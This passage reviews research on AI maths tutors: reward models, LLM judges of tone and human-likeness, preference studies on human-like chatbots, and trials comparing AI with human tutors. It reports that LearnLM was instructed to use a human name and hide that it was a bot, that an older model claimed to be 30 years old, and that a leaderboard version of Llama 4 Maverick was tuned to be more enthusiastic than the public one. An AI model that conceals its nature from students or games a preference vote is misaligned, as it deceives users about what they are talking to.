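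Macina and colleagues' final reward model gives empty praise low scores, at least in the examples they publish. A reply that called a wrong solution "a fantastic approach" scored −5.09, the lowest of the nine listed for that problem. Among novice tutors' messages, "That was a good try" came in the bottom quarter. Messages in the top quarter often began with praise too, but then asked a question about the maths. The rest of the training data probably helped. About 3,600 of the 8,100 pairs came from MathDial, where praise didn't distinguish the two replies, because the preferred one was a teacher's question and the rejected one was part of the written solution.

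Unequal weights alone also did not make a reward model better at predicting people's choices. Petukhova and Kochmar tested several models on 414 pairs of replies for which human preferences were known. Macina and colleagues' model picked the preferred reply 69% of the time, and models trained only on the weighted scores did so 68 or 69% of the time. The best model reached 74% after Petukhova and Kochmar added training pairs in which one reply was a rewrite of the other that dealt better with the student's mistake or misunderstanding. The comparison may favor Macina and colleagues' older model, because its training data included MRBench and may have included some of the test pairs.

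Macina and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each of six criteria and checked how often it ranked an expert's reply above a novice's. The actionability classifier did so 78% of the time and the tone classifier 46%, slightly below chance. For each criterion, the worst label counted as 0 and all others as 1. The worst label for tone is "offensive", and MRBench contains no offensive replies, so the tone classifier had no negative examples to learn from. Its result is therefore not evidence that tone can't separate experts from novices.

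MRBench's human labels are a better guide. Novices scored 90% on tone, and the experts have two conflicting tone scores. Depending on which is right, tone either barely separates the two groups or ranks the novices above the experts.

Equal weights can also change what an experiment seems to show. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had GPT-4o reply to children's mistakes from the Bridge data after reading different sets of advice on teaching. GPT-4o then rated each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human, and the average of the three ratings was the measure of quality. Replies scored 0.246 points higher when GPT-4o had worked out the advice from real teachers' replies than when teachers had stated it themselves. The gain was 0.448 on care, 0.119 on sounding human and 0.170 on usefulness, so care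 and sounding human accounted for about three-quarters of the overall gain. The gain in usefulness was not statistically significant.

### Software can often tell who wrote a reply

A high human-likeness score might suggest that nobody could tell the tutor from a person. The BEA 2025 competition tested something close to this in its fifth track, while the other four were about grading the teaching in tutors' replies. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* describes how teams received replies without the tutors' names and had to work out which of nine tutors had written each one. The nine were MRBench's seven models, the expert humans and the novices.

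The best of the 20 teams identified the tutor correctly 96.64% of the time, compared with 12% for always guessing the most common tutor. Its macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed replies and wrong guesses and weights each tutor equally, was 0.9698 out of 1.

Some of that success came from the format. Each tutor appeared only once per conversation, and the leading teams used this to rule out names their software had already assigned. Across all entries, accuracy ranged from 61% for the smaller Llama model to 79.5% for Phi-3. The expert humans came second, at 79.1%, and the organisers suggest that spelling mistakes made them easier to identify.

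The same organisers had decided not to score human-likeness because current models' replies were "overwhelmingly human-like". Both findings can be true, because the models write fluent text, which is what the criterion measures, and each tutor still has a recognisable style. Students might not notice these styles, since they haven't learned from labelled examples of all nine tutors as the software had. In the AutoTutor study of 2002, students reading transcripts couldn't tell the program's lines from those of human tutors.

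### Can an LLM judge score tone and human-likeness?

The nearly perfect scores at Berkeley came from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1. It gave the two GPT-4 tutors there the full human-likeness label more than 99% of the time, while human raters gave that label to GPT-4's replies in MRBench 89.6% of the time. The Berkeley tutors may have sounded more natural, or GPT-4.1 may be more lenient than a person.

Niousha and colleagues' check can't settle this. Two people labelled 20 of the replies. Averaged over all eight criteria, the judge's kappa was 0.65 with one person and 0.44 with the other, while the two people reached 0.76 with each other. If everyone answers "yes" on all 20 replies for one criterion, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is undefined (0/0). A small sample therefore can't show whether a judge would notice the rare robotic reply.

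Earlier judges did badly, including two small models that Maurya and colleagues tried, Prometheus 2 and Llama 3.1. On human-likeness, their correlations with the human labels for each tutor ran from −0.01 to 0.18, close to what random scores would give. On tone, the correlations ran from −0.06 down to −0.77, which is worse than random and suggests that something was reversed. The instructions numbered the tone labels from 1 for "encouraging" to 3 for "offensive", so a model that gave better replies higher numbers would produce negative correlations. But the correlations were also mostly negative for revealing the answer, where 3 was the desirable label, so the numbering can't be the whole explanation. Maurya and colleagues suggest that neither model had learned enough about teaching.

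Larger models agree more closely with human raters, especially on tone. Cho and colleagues asked experienced tutors to rate 40 replies, with six tutors rating each reply, and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.79 for care and 0.53 for sounding human. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors treat different groups of students fairly, reports agreement between judge and human of 0.94 or higher on tone and 0.79 on scaffolding and actionability, using a measure similar to kappa. Its example shows that tone is easier to judge because a set phrase can be enough to decide it. The judge accepted the tone of one reply because "That's a good start, but" softened the correction. However, the judge also credited a question as scaffolding when the human rater saw that the same reply had already given away the answer.

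People also disagree about which replies sound human, which partly explains the judge's weaker result there. Cho and colleagues measured how much the differences in tutors' ratings reflected the replies rather than the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average of six tutors' ratings scored 0.78 to 0.81 for care and 0.58 to 0.64 for sounding human. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a single tutor would score about 0.4 for care and 0.2 for sounding human. Most of MRBench's labels come from a single rater, but its raters were trained and chose from only three labels, so they may have been more consistent.

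LLM judges can also exaggerate the difference between tutors. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), human and LLM raters compared the same pairs of tutoring conversations on four qualities. Both groups favoured the same tutor overall, but the LLM raters' preferences were much stronger, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human scores.

Even a recent model is an unreliable judge of the criteria that matter more for teaching. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge of mistake recognition, mistake location, guidance and actionability. It matched the human label 66% of the time, compared with 72% for a much smaller model that they had trained for the task. Their tool doesn't score tone or human-likeness. A developer who relies on LLM judges may therefore get the most dependable numbers for tone, which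 was not on the list that Petukhova and Kochmar's raters drew up.

### A minimum standard

Criteria that nearly every tutor passes can be defended in the same way as a brake test, which is still useful even though nearly every new car passes it. Niousha and colleagues similarly see the whole rubric as a bar that a tutor should clear before students use it.

The MRBench scores for human-likeness partly support this. The two models with the lowest human-likeness, Phi-3 and Gemini, also gave the worst guidance. Among the other five, which all scored about 90% or higher, the two that gave the best guidance, GPT-4 and the large Llama model, had the lowest human-likeness scores. This pattern fits a minimum standard, where a low score is a warning and differences near the top mean little.

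The warning may be redundant, though. In one case from Petukhova and Kochmar, Phi-3 answered a student and then invented more student questions and its own replies for more than nine turns. Raters gave it a "no" for human-likeness, but also for coherence and actionability, either of which would have been enough to reject it. Human-likeness alone would catch a correct, clear and useful reply that sounds mechanical, which a minimum standard probably shouldn't reject. It would also count against the one in eight expert human replies that didn't get the full label.

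Tone makes sense as a minimum standard, since no school wants a tutor that insults children, but none of the 1,596 replies in MRBench or the 10,235 at Berkeley were offensive. If a tutor is offensive in a share $p$ of its replies, the chance of seeing no offensive replies among $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 10,235 inoffensive replies are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 3,400. At that rate, a course with 20,000 replies a semester would produce about six offensive replies.

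The calculation also assumes that the judge would recognise an insult. The Berkeley data can't confirm this because it seems to contain no insults. Developers who want to use tone as a safety check would probably learn more by testing the tutor with difficult messages, such as those from an abusive or despairing student, than by scoring thousands of routine replies.

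## Do people prefer chatbots that sound human?

Maurya and colleagues expect students to connect better with a tutor that seems human. Researchers have studied whether people want a chatbot to seem human, but mostly with general-purpose chatbots. None of the main datasets is about tutoring. Their users asked about politics, code, food or their own problems, and nobody tested whether they learned anything.

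### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a score called HumT for how human-like the tone of a text is. They start from the observation that "I love you!" sounds like something a particular person said, while "2 + 2 = 4" could come from anywhere. To put a number on this, they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that can estimate how probable any string of words is:

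$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \text{ after "he said" or "she said"})}{P(s \text{ after "it said"})}$$

To score "Hello!", GPT-2 estimates the probabilities of "He said Hello!", "She said Hello!" and "It said Hello!". The first two probabilities are added together, then divided by the third, and the score is the logarithm of the result. If the first two sentences were together three times as probable as the third, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. "Hello!" scores above 0 because people say hello much more often than things do in the text GPT-2 learned from. Computer code scores below 0. The score uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so for a long reply it mostly reflects the opening.

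Cheng and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Four students who knew the project labelled whether each of 60 chatbot replies and 60 web texts seemed to come from something human-like. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.6, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. Text written by people also scored higher than chatbots' answers to the same prompts.

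HumT roughly measures how much a text resembles one person talking to another, which is not the same as the human-likeness criterion in tutoring rubrics. "You can call me Claude" gets a human-like score, although only a machine would be likely to say it. A clear, textbook-style explanation would probably get a low score, but a rater choosing between "natural" and "robotic" might well call it natural.

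Cheng and colleagues used the same method with other phrases to score four social impressions, and they call these scores SocioT. The table lists some of the phrases and how strongly each impression correlates with HumT in chatbot replies.

| Impression | A text scores high if it fits after | A text scores low if it fits after | Correlation with HumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My partner said" | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
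| High status | "He commanded", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He asked" | −0.80 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
| Warmth | "The friend said", "The mentor said" | "The enemy said", "The examiner said" | 0.45 |

By this measure, a human-like tone is mostly intimate and low in status, and it is much less closely tied to warmth. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because GPT-2 produces all the scores, and chatty wording probably makes a text likelier after both "she said" and "my friend said". Cheng and colleagues warn that closeness and warmth from a program can lead people to rely on it too much, and that a voice that is both feminine and low in status repeats an old stereotype. Low-status texts also contain more question marks, so a tutor that guides students with questions would probably score lower on status than one that lectures.

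### Which replies people chose

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of replies with recorded preferences. In all five, the preferred replies were less human-like on average. An AI model, not people, supplied the preferences in one collection, UltraFeedback. Two others come from people using chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies to the same message and vote. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged replies from more than 20 models, often on controversial topics such as abortion.

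The gap was largest in PRISM, where the preferred replies had a mean score of 0.04 and the others 0.08. Cheng and colleagues' text swaps the two numbers, which contradicts their conclusion. The scores are logarithms, so the preferred replies were about $e^{0.04} \approx 1.04$ times as probable after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", and the others about $e^{0.08} \approx 1.08$ times. Cheng and colleagues describe this difference by calling the preferred replies 4% less human-like.

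The largest gap in the five collections is only four percent. With this many examples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. A developer choosing a style would want to know how often the less human-like reply won, and a difference between averages doesn't show that.

The exception was greetings in PRISM, for which the preferred replies scored 3% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies scored lower on all ten topics that Cheng and colleagues identified. The difference was significant for academic questions but not for maths, the usual subject of the tutoring benchmarks. In PRISM, preferences did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or experience with language models.

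### Training a model to sound less human

If people prefer a less human-like tone, a developer could train a model to use one. Cheng and colleagues call their method for this DumT. They trained a small Llama 3 model on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one, so that it became more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. The resulting model had a lower average HumT score than both the original and a comparison model trained on 500 preferred replies without regard to tone.

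They then recruited 492 Americans online and showed them pairs of replies from the original model and the DumT model, using 500 prompts on which DumT's reply was clearly less human-like. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. DumT won 40% of the pairs and the original model 36%; the rest presumably had no majority. The difference isn't statistically significant. If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. DumT's lead was biggest on prompts from PRISM (44% to 35%) and almost vanished on prompts from UltraFeedback (38% to 37%).

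The study also had participants compare DumT only with the original model, not with the model trained on preferred replies regardless of tone. Even a clear win for DumT could therefore have come from training on preferred replies in general.

People who chose the original model called it friendly, personable, casual or engaging, and one said it felt less robotic. Many who chose DumT said its replies were less wordy or more to the point. Others objected to pretence. When the parent of a five-year-old asked how to tell the child about a death in the family, the original model began by saying it was so sorry, and one rater disliked this because AIs "do not feel things".

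Two of the prompts resemble questions a student might ask. When someone asked why the sky is blue, the original model opened with "What a great question!" while DumT went straight to the scattering of sunlight. The rater preferred DumT and complained of "bestie vibes" in the other reply. But on a question about the history of computer chips, another rater preferred the reply that began by praising the question, which they found more human and friendly.

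Cheng and colleagues also tried instructing a model to sound less human. People disliked the results, which often seemed mechanical and awkwardly worded. So people may dislike the robotic text that the tutoring criterion penalizes and still slightly prefer replies that don't imitate a friend.

### Tone, length or quality?

Cheng and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt, which rules out differences in topic. But the replies still differed in other ways that could explain people's choices.

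One of these is length. Texts with high HumT scores tend to have fewer words and shorter sentences, and people tend to vote for longer replies. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used a language model to decide which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how well this matched the human choice. It measures the match as kappa times the share of pairs in which one reply showed more of the trait. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to choose the reply with more of the trait.

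| Trait | PRISM | Chatbot Arena, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| More concise | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| More formal language | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| More casual language | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| More emotion | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, where the HumT gap was largest, people tended to prefer long, formal and slightly friendlier replies, which suggests that they had nothing against friendliness. They disliked casual language a little and short replies much more, and low HumT scores go with long, formal text. The figures for casual language are less reliable than the rest, because a second language model that Findeis and colleagues used as a check sometimes gave very different labels for which replies were casual.

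Directness is another possible explanation. In one pair from Chatbot Arena, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. One model replies "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the other lists ways to do it. The second reply is less human-like, but it's the only one that answers the question.

The replies also came from older models, such as the first Claude, GPT-3.5 and Dolly, a small open model that told a user it was 30 years old. A user who preferred the other model's reply, which said it was an AI, may have been rejecting a false statement rather than a human tone. Chatbots have since become more sociable. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by about one point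 a year on a ten-point scale.

Later votes on Chatbot Arena suggest the opposite of the HumT result. *Sentiment Control*, a 2025 analysis by the site's operators, used a language model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A positive tone still helped after the operators adjusted for emojis and formatting.

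Both results could be right, because "very positive" here means enthusiastic and encouraging, and a reply can be both without sounding like a friend's text message. The operators also warn that cheerful replies may simply come from better models. Developers may have adapted their models to the voters too. Findeis and colleagues found that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena was far more enthusiastic and wordy than the version released to the public. The competing version was one of the models that dropped in the rankings once the operators adjusted for style and sentiment.

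### Changing the chatbot's manner in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change how a chatbot behaves while keeping the same underlying model. The largest cross-country experiments are in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more or much more human-like chatbot. This preference was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States.

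That seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the participants probably meant something else by "human-like". When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Someone who wants a more human-like chatbot may therefore want one that follows the conversation better, which doesn't require small talk.

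In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, knowing that it was an AI. The versions differed in design and sociability. The human-like design had a first name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, while the machine-like design had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions, while the less sociable ones had a factual manner.

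People rated the chatbot version with both human-like design and high sociability 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it modestly more messages (0.25 standard deviations). This version wrote more, which may have encouraged people to do the same.

Trust did not change overall. To measure it, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions, and the researchers could rule out an average difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change either.

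The effects differed between countries, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with the human-like design but no added sociability had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers speculate that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. The country results rest on about 100 people per version, so the researchers treat them as exploratory. The experiments also covered only short, casual chats, where less is at stake than when a student relies on a tutor's explanation before an exam.

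Another experiment included topics closer to schoolwork. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly of student age, discuss biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers separately set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. Ratings were on a seven-point scale.

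Raising warmth from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human-like, with most of that gain coming by the medium level. Competence had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but it raised trust by 2.3 points and perceived usefulness by 3.0, compared with 0.6 and 0.5 for warmth. Although this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of competence, since few real chatbots are as incompetent as the minimal setting, a friendly manner did little to make up for poor answers.

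The abstract reports that personal topics such as relationships strengthened these effects. The analysis gives weaker support for this, because no direct comparison between topics remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Does the appeal last?

Both of those experiments took place in a single session, but a student may use a tutor for a whole semester. Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The five resulting versions of the same Llama model ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have life experiences and took an interest in the user.

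Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100. They liked moderate versions best, and the strongest version put some of them off. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The appeal also faded. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as they came to enjoy the sociable chatbot a little less and the cold one more. Ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same, and a month of use brought no measurable benefit to participants' wellbeing. A vote after a single reply, as on Chatbot Arena, would therefore exaggerate how much users will enjoy a sociable style after a few weeks.

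Users can also distinguish a friendly manner from a claim to be human. *PRISM-X* (2026) lists user preferences about courtesy and kindness separately from those about whether an AI should seem human, which mainly concern not pretending to be a person. A single score for human-likeness would mix the two.

### What users miss in a supportive reply

Even a strong and lasting preference would not show that a reply is good for the person who receives it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

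Two other language models then scored the replies on three behaviours: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's explanation of events or moral judgement of others). The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the standard ones. But the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the reverse. For example, the friend replies agreed with the person's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies.

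Ordinary readers found the replies about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults, who didn't know which instructions had produced which reply, to rate helpfulness out of 4. The friend replies scored 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the standard replies 2.73. The friend and therapist ratings were close enough to count as equivalent under a margin the researchers had set in advance.

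The readers also had trouble spotting endorsement when asked to look for it. Two raters with clinical training agreed on 30 instances, and the majority of ordinary readers caught 18 of them (60%). They caught 86% of the instances of soothing, so they seem to have noticed the comfort in a reply more easily than the endorsement that came with it.

The clinical raters did not necessarily think the friend replies were worse. Chi and colleagues asked them to record what each reply did, not which they preferred, and agreeing with someone is sometimes right, for instance when another person has treated them unfairly. The raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.40 between them, and with only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The ordinary readers were judging replies to strangers' problems, so the people who wrote the posts might have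 reacted differently.

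## How do AI tutors compare with human tutors in text chat?

We can learn little about teaching from votes on general chatbots, so some researchers have compared AI tutors with human tutors directly. In the most useful comparisons, people aren't told whether a human or an AI is writing, so that their opinions of AI don't affect how they react to the messages. Other studies measure those opinions separately by changing only whether the tutor is labeled as human or AI.

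### Blind judgements of transcripts

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues compared human and AI tutoring on 210 maths word problems. The human conversations came from MathDial, in which tutors with teaching experience chatted with a simulated student. The AI conversations came from MWPTutor, which tutored the same simulated student using messages written by GPT-4 and fixed rules to guard against incorrect feedback. The researchers also looked at plain GPT-4o, but its tutoring had some fault in 6 of the 30 problems they checked, and they saw little point in judging the empathy of a tutor that gets the maths wrong.

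They cut each conversation to its first five turns and showed the two openings side by side to 35 people recruited online who reported teaching experience. Five of these raters judged each pair, choosing which tutor was more engaging, more empathetic, better at scaffolding and more concise, or calling it a tie. The raters were not told that an AI was involved.

Each vote for the AI tutor counted as 1, each vote for the human tutor as −1, and a tie as 0, so five votes added up to a score between −5 and 5. Dividing the average score by five gives the AI tutor's lead as a share of the votes.

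| Quality | Average score | AI tutor's lead (percentage points) | Agreement between judges (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding | 0.55 | 11 | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 0.55 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Engagement (not statistically significant) | 0.25 | 5 | 0.22 |

According to the abstract, 80% of the judges preferred the AI tutor more often on empathy. The AI tutor's lead was only 13 points, or about 57% to 43% if nobody called a tie. Both figures can be true because a judge who picks the AI 16 times out of 30 counts towards the 80% just as much as one who picks it 28 times. Most judges leaned slightly towards the AI tutor, but the very low kappas mean they often disagreed about which conversations showed more empathy.

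Some of the votes probably reflect a general impression, because each judge's answers on the four qualities agreed with each other more than different judges' answers on the same quality did. The AI tutor won on conciseness even though its full conversation was longer than the human's in 135 cases and shorter in only 68. The judges saw only five turns and were told to look at how much progress the tutor made in them. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the human tutors may have started slowly and sped up later, partly by telling the student things.

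The engagement votes are more informative, because they depended on whether the AI tutor used the student's work, even though its fluent style stayed the same. When part of the student's solution matched one it had stored, the AI tutor pointed out how far the student had got and continued from there. In these conversations the judges found it more engaging than the human tutor, with an average score of 1.42. Otherwise it ignored the student's work and started again, and the judges found the human tutor more engaging, with an average score of −0.84. The judges hadn't seen the student's solution and may have thought the restart pointless.

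This is weak evidence that AI tutors are kinder than people. The human tutors were chatting with a simulated student who couldn't get discouraged, and Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that this reduced their effort. They also typed without a spell-checker, and the resulting mistakes may have put the judges off. Since there were no real students, nobody could measure learning.

Students judging feedback on their own work may see it differently. In *Assessing Student Perceptions and Use of Instructor versus AI-Generated Feedback*, Er, Akçapınar and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students in a programming course to feedback from an instructor or an AI, without telling them the source. The students found the instructor's feedback more useful, and those who received it improved their assignments more. But when Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2026) pooled 41 studies in *How Does Artificial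 Intelligence Compare to Human Feedback?*, they found no statistically significant difference in learning performance between AI and human feedback. Unlike someone writing comments on a finished assignment, though, a tutor in a chat can notice that an explanation has failed and try another.

### A trial in real maths lessons

The LearnLM trial did use conversations with real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week experiment with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching. Eedi is a British company whose website gives students multiple-choice maths questions, with each wrong option linked to a common misconception.

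Students got help when they answered the first question of a study unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive static hints, which were messages written in advance about the likely misconception, and the other 74 to text chats. For each chat, the website randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM drafting messages, each of which a human tutor approved, edited or replaced. The same students had both, so differences between students can't easily explain a difference between the two kinds of chat.

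When students agreed to take part, the researchers told them that their tutors might use AI. The chat window looked the same either way, so students didn't know when a tutor was using it. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name, such as Claire, and said "Do not let students know you are a bot". They also included a ready-made reply asking rude students to remember that "you are speaking to a real person!" That claim was partly true, because a qualified teacher was reading the chat and approving each message.

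The table gives students' success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, each of which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Static hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake on the next try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
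| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Correcting the original mistake is poor evidence of learning, because the student has just discussed that question with a tutor. The first question of the next unit is better evidence, because it covers a new topic and the student answers it before getting any help. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on this question after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM Team put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is promising, but the interval includes no difference. Students who had needed no help in the previous unit got the question right 69.0% of the time, so supervised LearnLM brought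 struggling students close to that level, at least for the rest of the day. The analysis counted only students who went on to the next unit the same day.

The winning side in the trial was LearnLM supervised by seventeen experienced teachers, who could rewrite anything it drafted. The trial therefore compared teachers working alone with teachers working with an AI.

### The larger follow-up

Eedi and Google DeepMind then ran a bigger trial in which each student kept the same kind of help throughout, so that any effect could build up. According to the trial's registration by Brazão (2026), *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the main outcome was the change in scores on Star Maths, a standardised test that adapts its questions to the student. Raising these scores is much harder for a tutor than helping a student answer the next question on the same website.

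The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 students in 10 UK schools, who practised for one lesson a week from April to July. The four groups received static help, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor that also had a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits. When students then tried similar questions, those who had received static help got 43% of them right. Those who had chatted with a tutor got between 56% and 58% right, and it made little difference whether the tutor was a human or an AI.

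None of this carried over to scores on the Star Maths test. Among the 916 students who took the test before and after, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with static help. Those with human tutors scored slightly lower than both groups, probably because tutored students covered less material in more depth. Both kinds of tutoring seemed to help girls a little and may have hurt boys' progress.

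The follow-up measured success on similar questions rather than on a new topic, so it didn't test exactly the same thing as the first trial. But a tie is well within the first trial's interval, and the simplest reading is that supervised AI and expert humans teach about equally well by text. Students also received little tutoring, at 30 to 35 minutes a week. More than a fifth of the 1,179 students didn't take both tests, which could distort the comparison if the missing students differed between groups.

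### What the supervising tutors changed

In the first trial, experienced teachers reviewed messages drafted by LearnLM, an AI tutor, while real students waited. Their edits show what they thought it got wrong. Of the 3,617 drafts, they sent 74.4% unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Only five drafts contained factual errors, and none was harmful.

Pacing was the main reason for 44% of the edits, or about 11% of all drafts. LearnLM often kept asking questions to check understanding after the student had found the right answer, and tutors stepped in because students got frustrated and lost interest. One tutor described a child who had the answer, knew why, and only wanted to know whether they could go. In another case, LearnLM asked a student to explain why the correct option was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation.

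About a third of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate. Another 19.5%, affecting about one draft in twenty, changed its tone or persona. Some of these changes were tiny, such as replacing LearnLM's opening "Okay" with "Great", which is roughly the difference between neutral and encouraging on MRBench's tone criterion. Many others removed an emoji. One tutor said that LearnLM's frequent use of emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that students noticed, but at least one version of its instructions had told it to use "a creative variety of emojis", so the fault was in the instruction writer's idea of a friendly tutor.

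The pacing edits are harder to judge. Eedi's working hypothesis is that LearnLM came out ahead in the first trial because it asked students to think about their own reasoning, while the human tutors diagnosed the misconception and fixed it as quickly as they could. If so, the supervisors may sometimes have deleted questions that helped. Or their edits may have kept impatient students in the chat long enough to learn something. The trial can't separate these possibilities because supervisors chose when to intervene, often when a student was already fed up. A fair test would randomly choose which chats a supervisor could cut short.

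Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If this led them to ask better questions in the chats they handled alone, the trial would have understated the AI's advantage.

### A study that favoured the human tutors

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports on a study that found AI maths teaching fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), which almost certainly covers the same study, reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

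The China Science Daily article *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026) gives more detail. The researchers recruited students aged 16 and over at one English college. AI tutoring may have helped the students keep trying when they met a difficult problem, but human teachers were better at helping them master such problems and at easing the stress of studying. The finding on stress contrasts with the ratings from Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' judges, who rated the AI tutor higher on empathy. However, the two studies asked different people. Someone outside the chat who reads five turns can judge whether the tutor's words are kind, but only the student can say whether they relieved stress.

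The AI in this study was mostly accurate but still did worse than the human tutors, so accuracy alone doesn't explain who teaches better. The study covered only one college, so it can't overturn the Eedi trials, in which the students were younger and a teacher supervised every AI message. But it makes it risky to assume that an AI would do as well without that supervision.

The British government has made a similar assumption. Schools Week reports that when the government announced an AI tutoring scheme, it cited Education Endowment Foundation research showing that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months. Those studies were of tuition by adults. The foundation's head, Becky Francis, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

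### Who asks and who explains

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Real Is AI Tutoring?*, compared transcripts of 49 maths conversations between university volunteers and fifth-graders in Yunnan, China, with 49 simulated ones. To simulate each conversation, they gave GPT-4o the same problem and the volunteer's basic approach. One copy of the model played the teacher, another the student, and a third supervised the exchange.

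They then labelled what each turn did, such as asking a question, giving a hint or explaining. The volunteers asked more questions and gave simple feedback such as "Good job" more often, while the AI teacher explained more. The volunteers usually asked a question and the child gave a factual answer. The AI teacher usually explained something and the simulated student replied "okay" or "mm".

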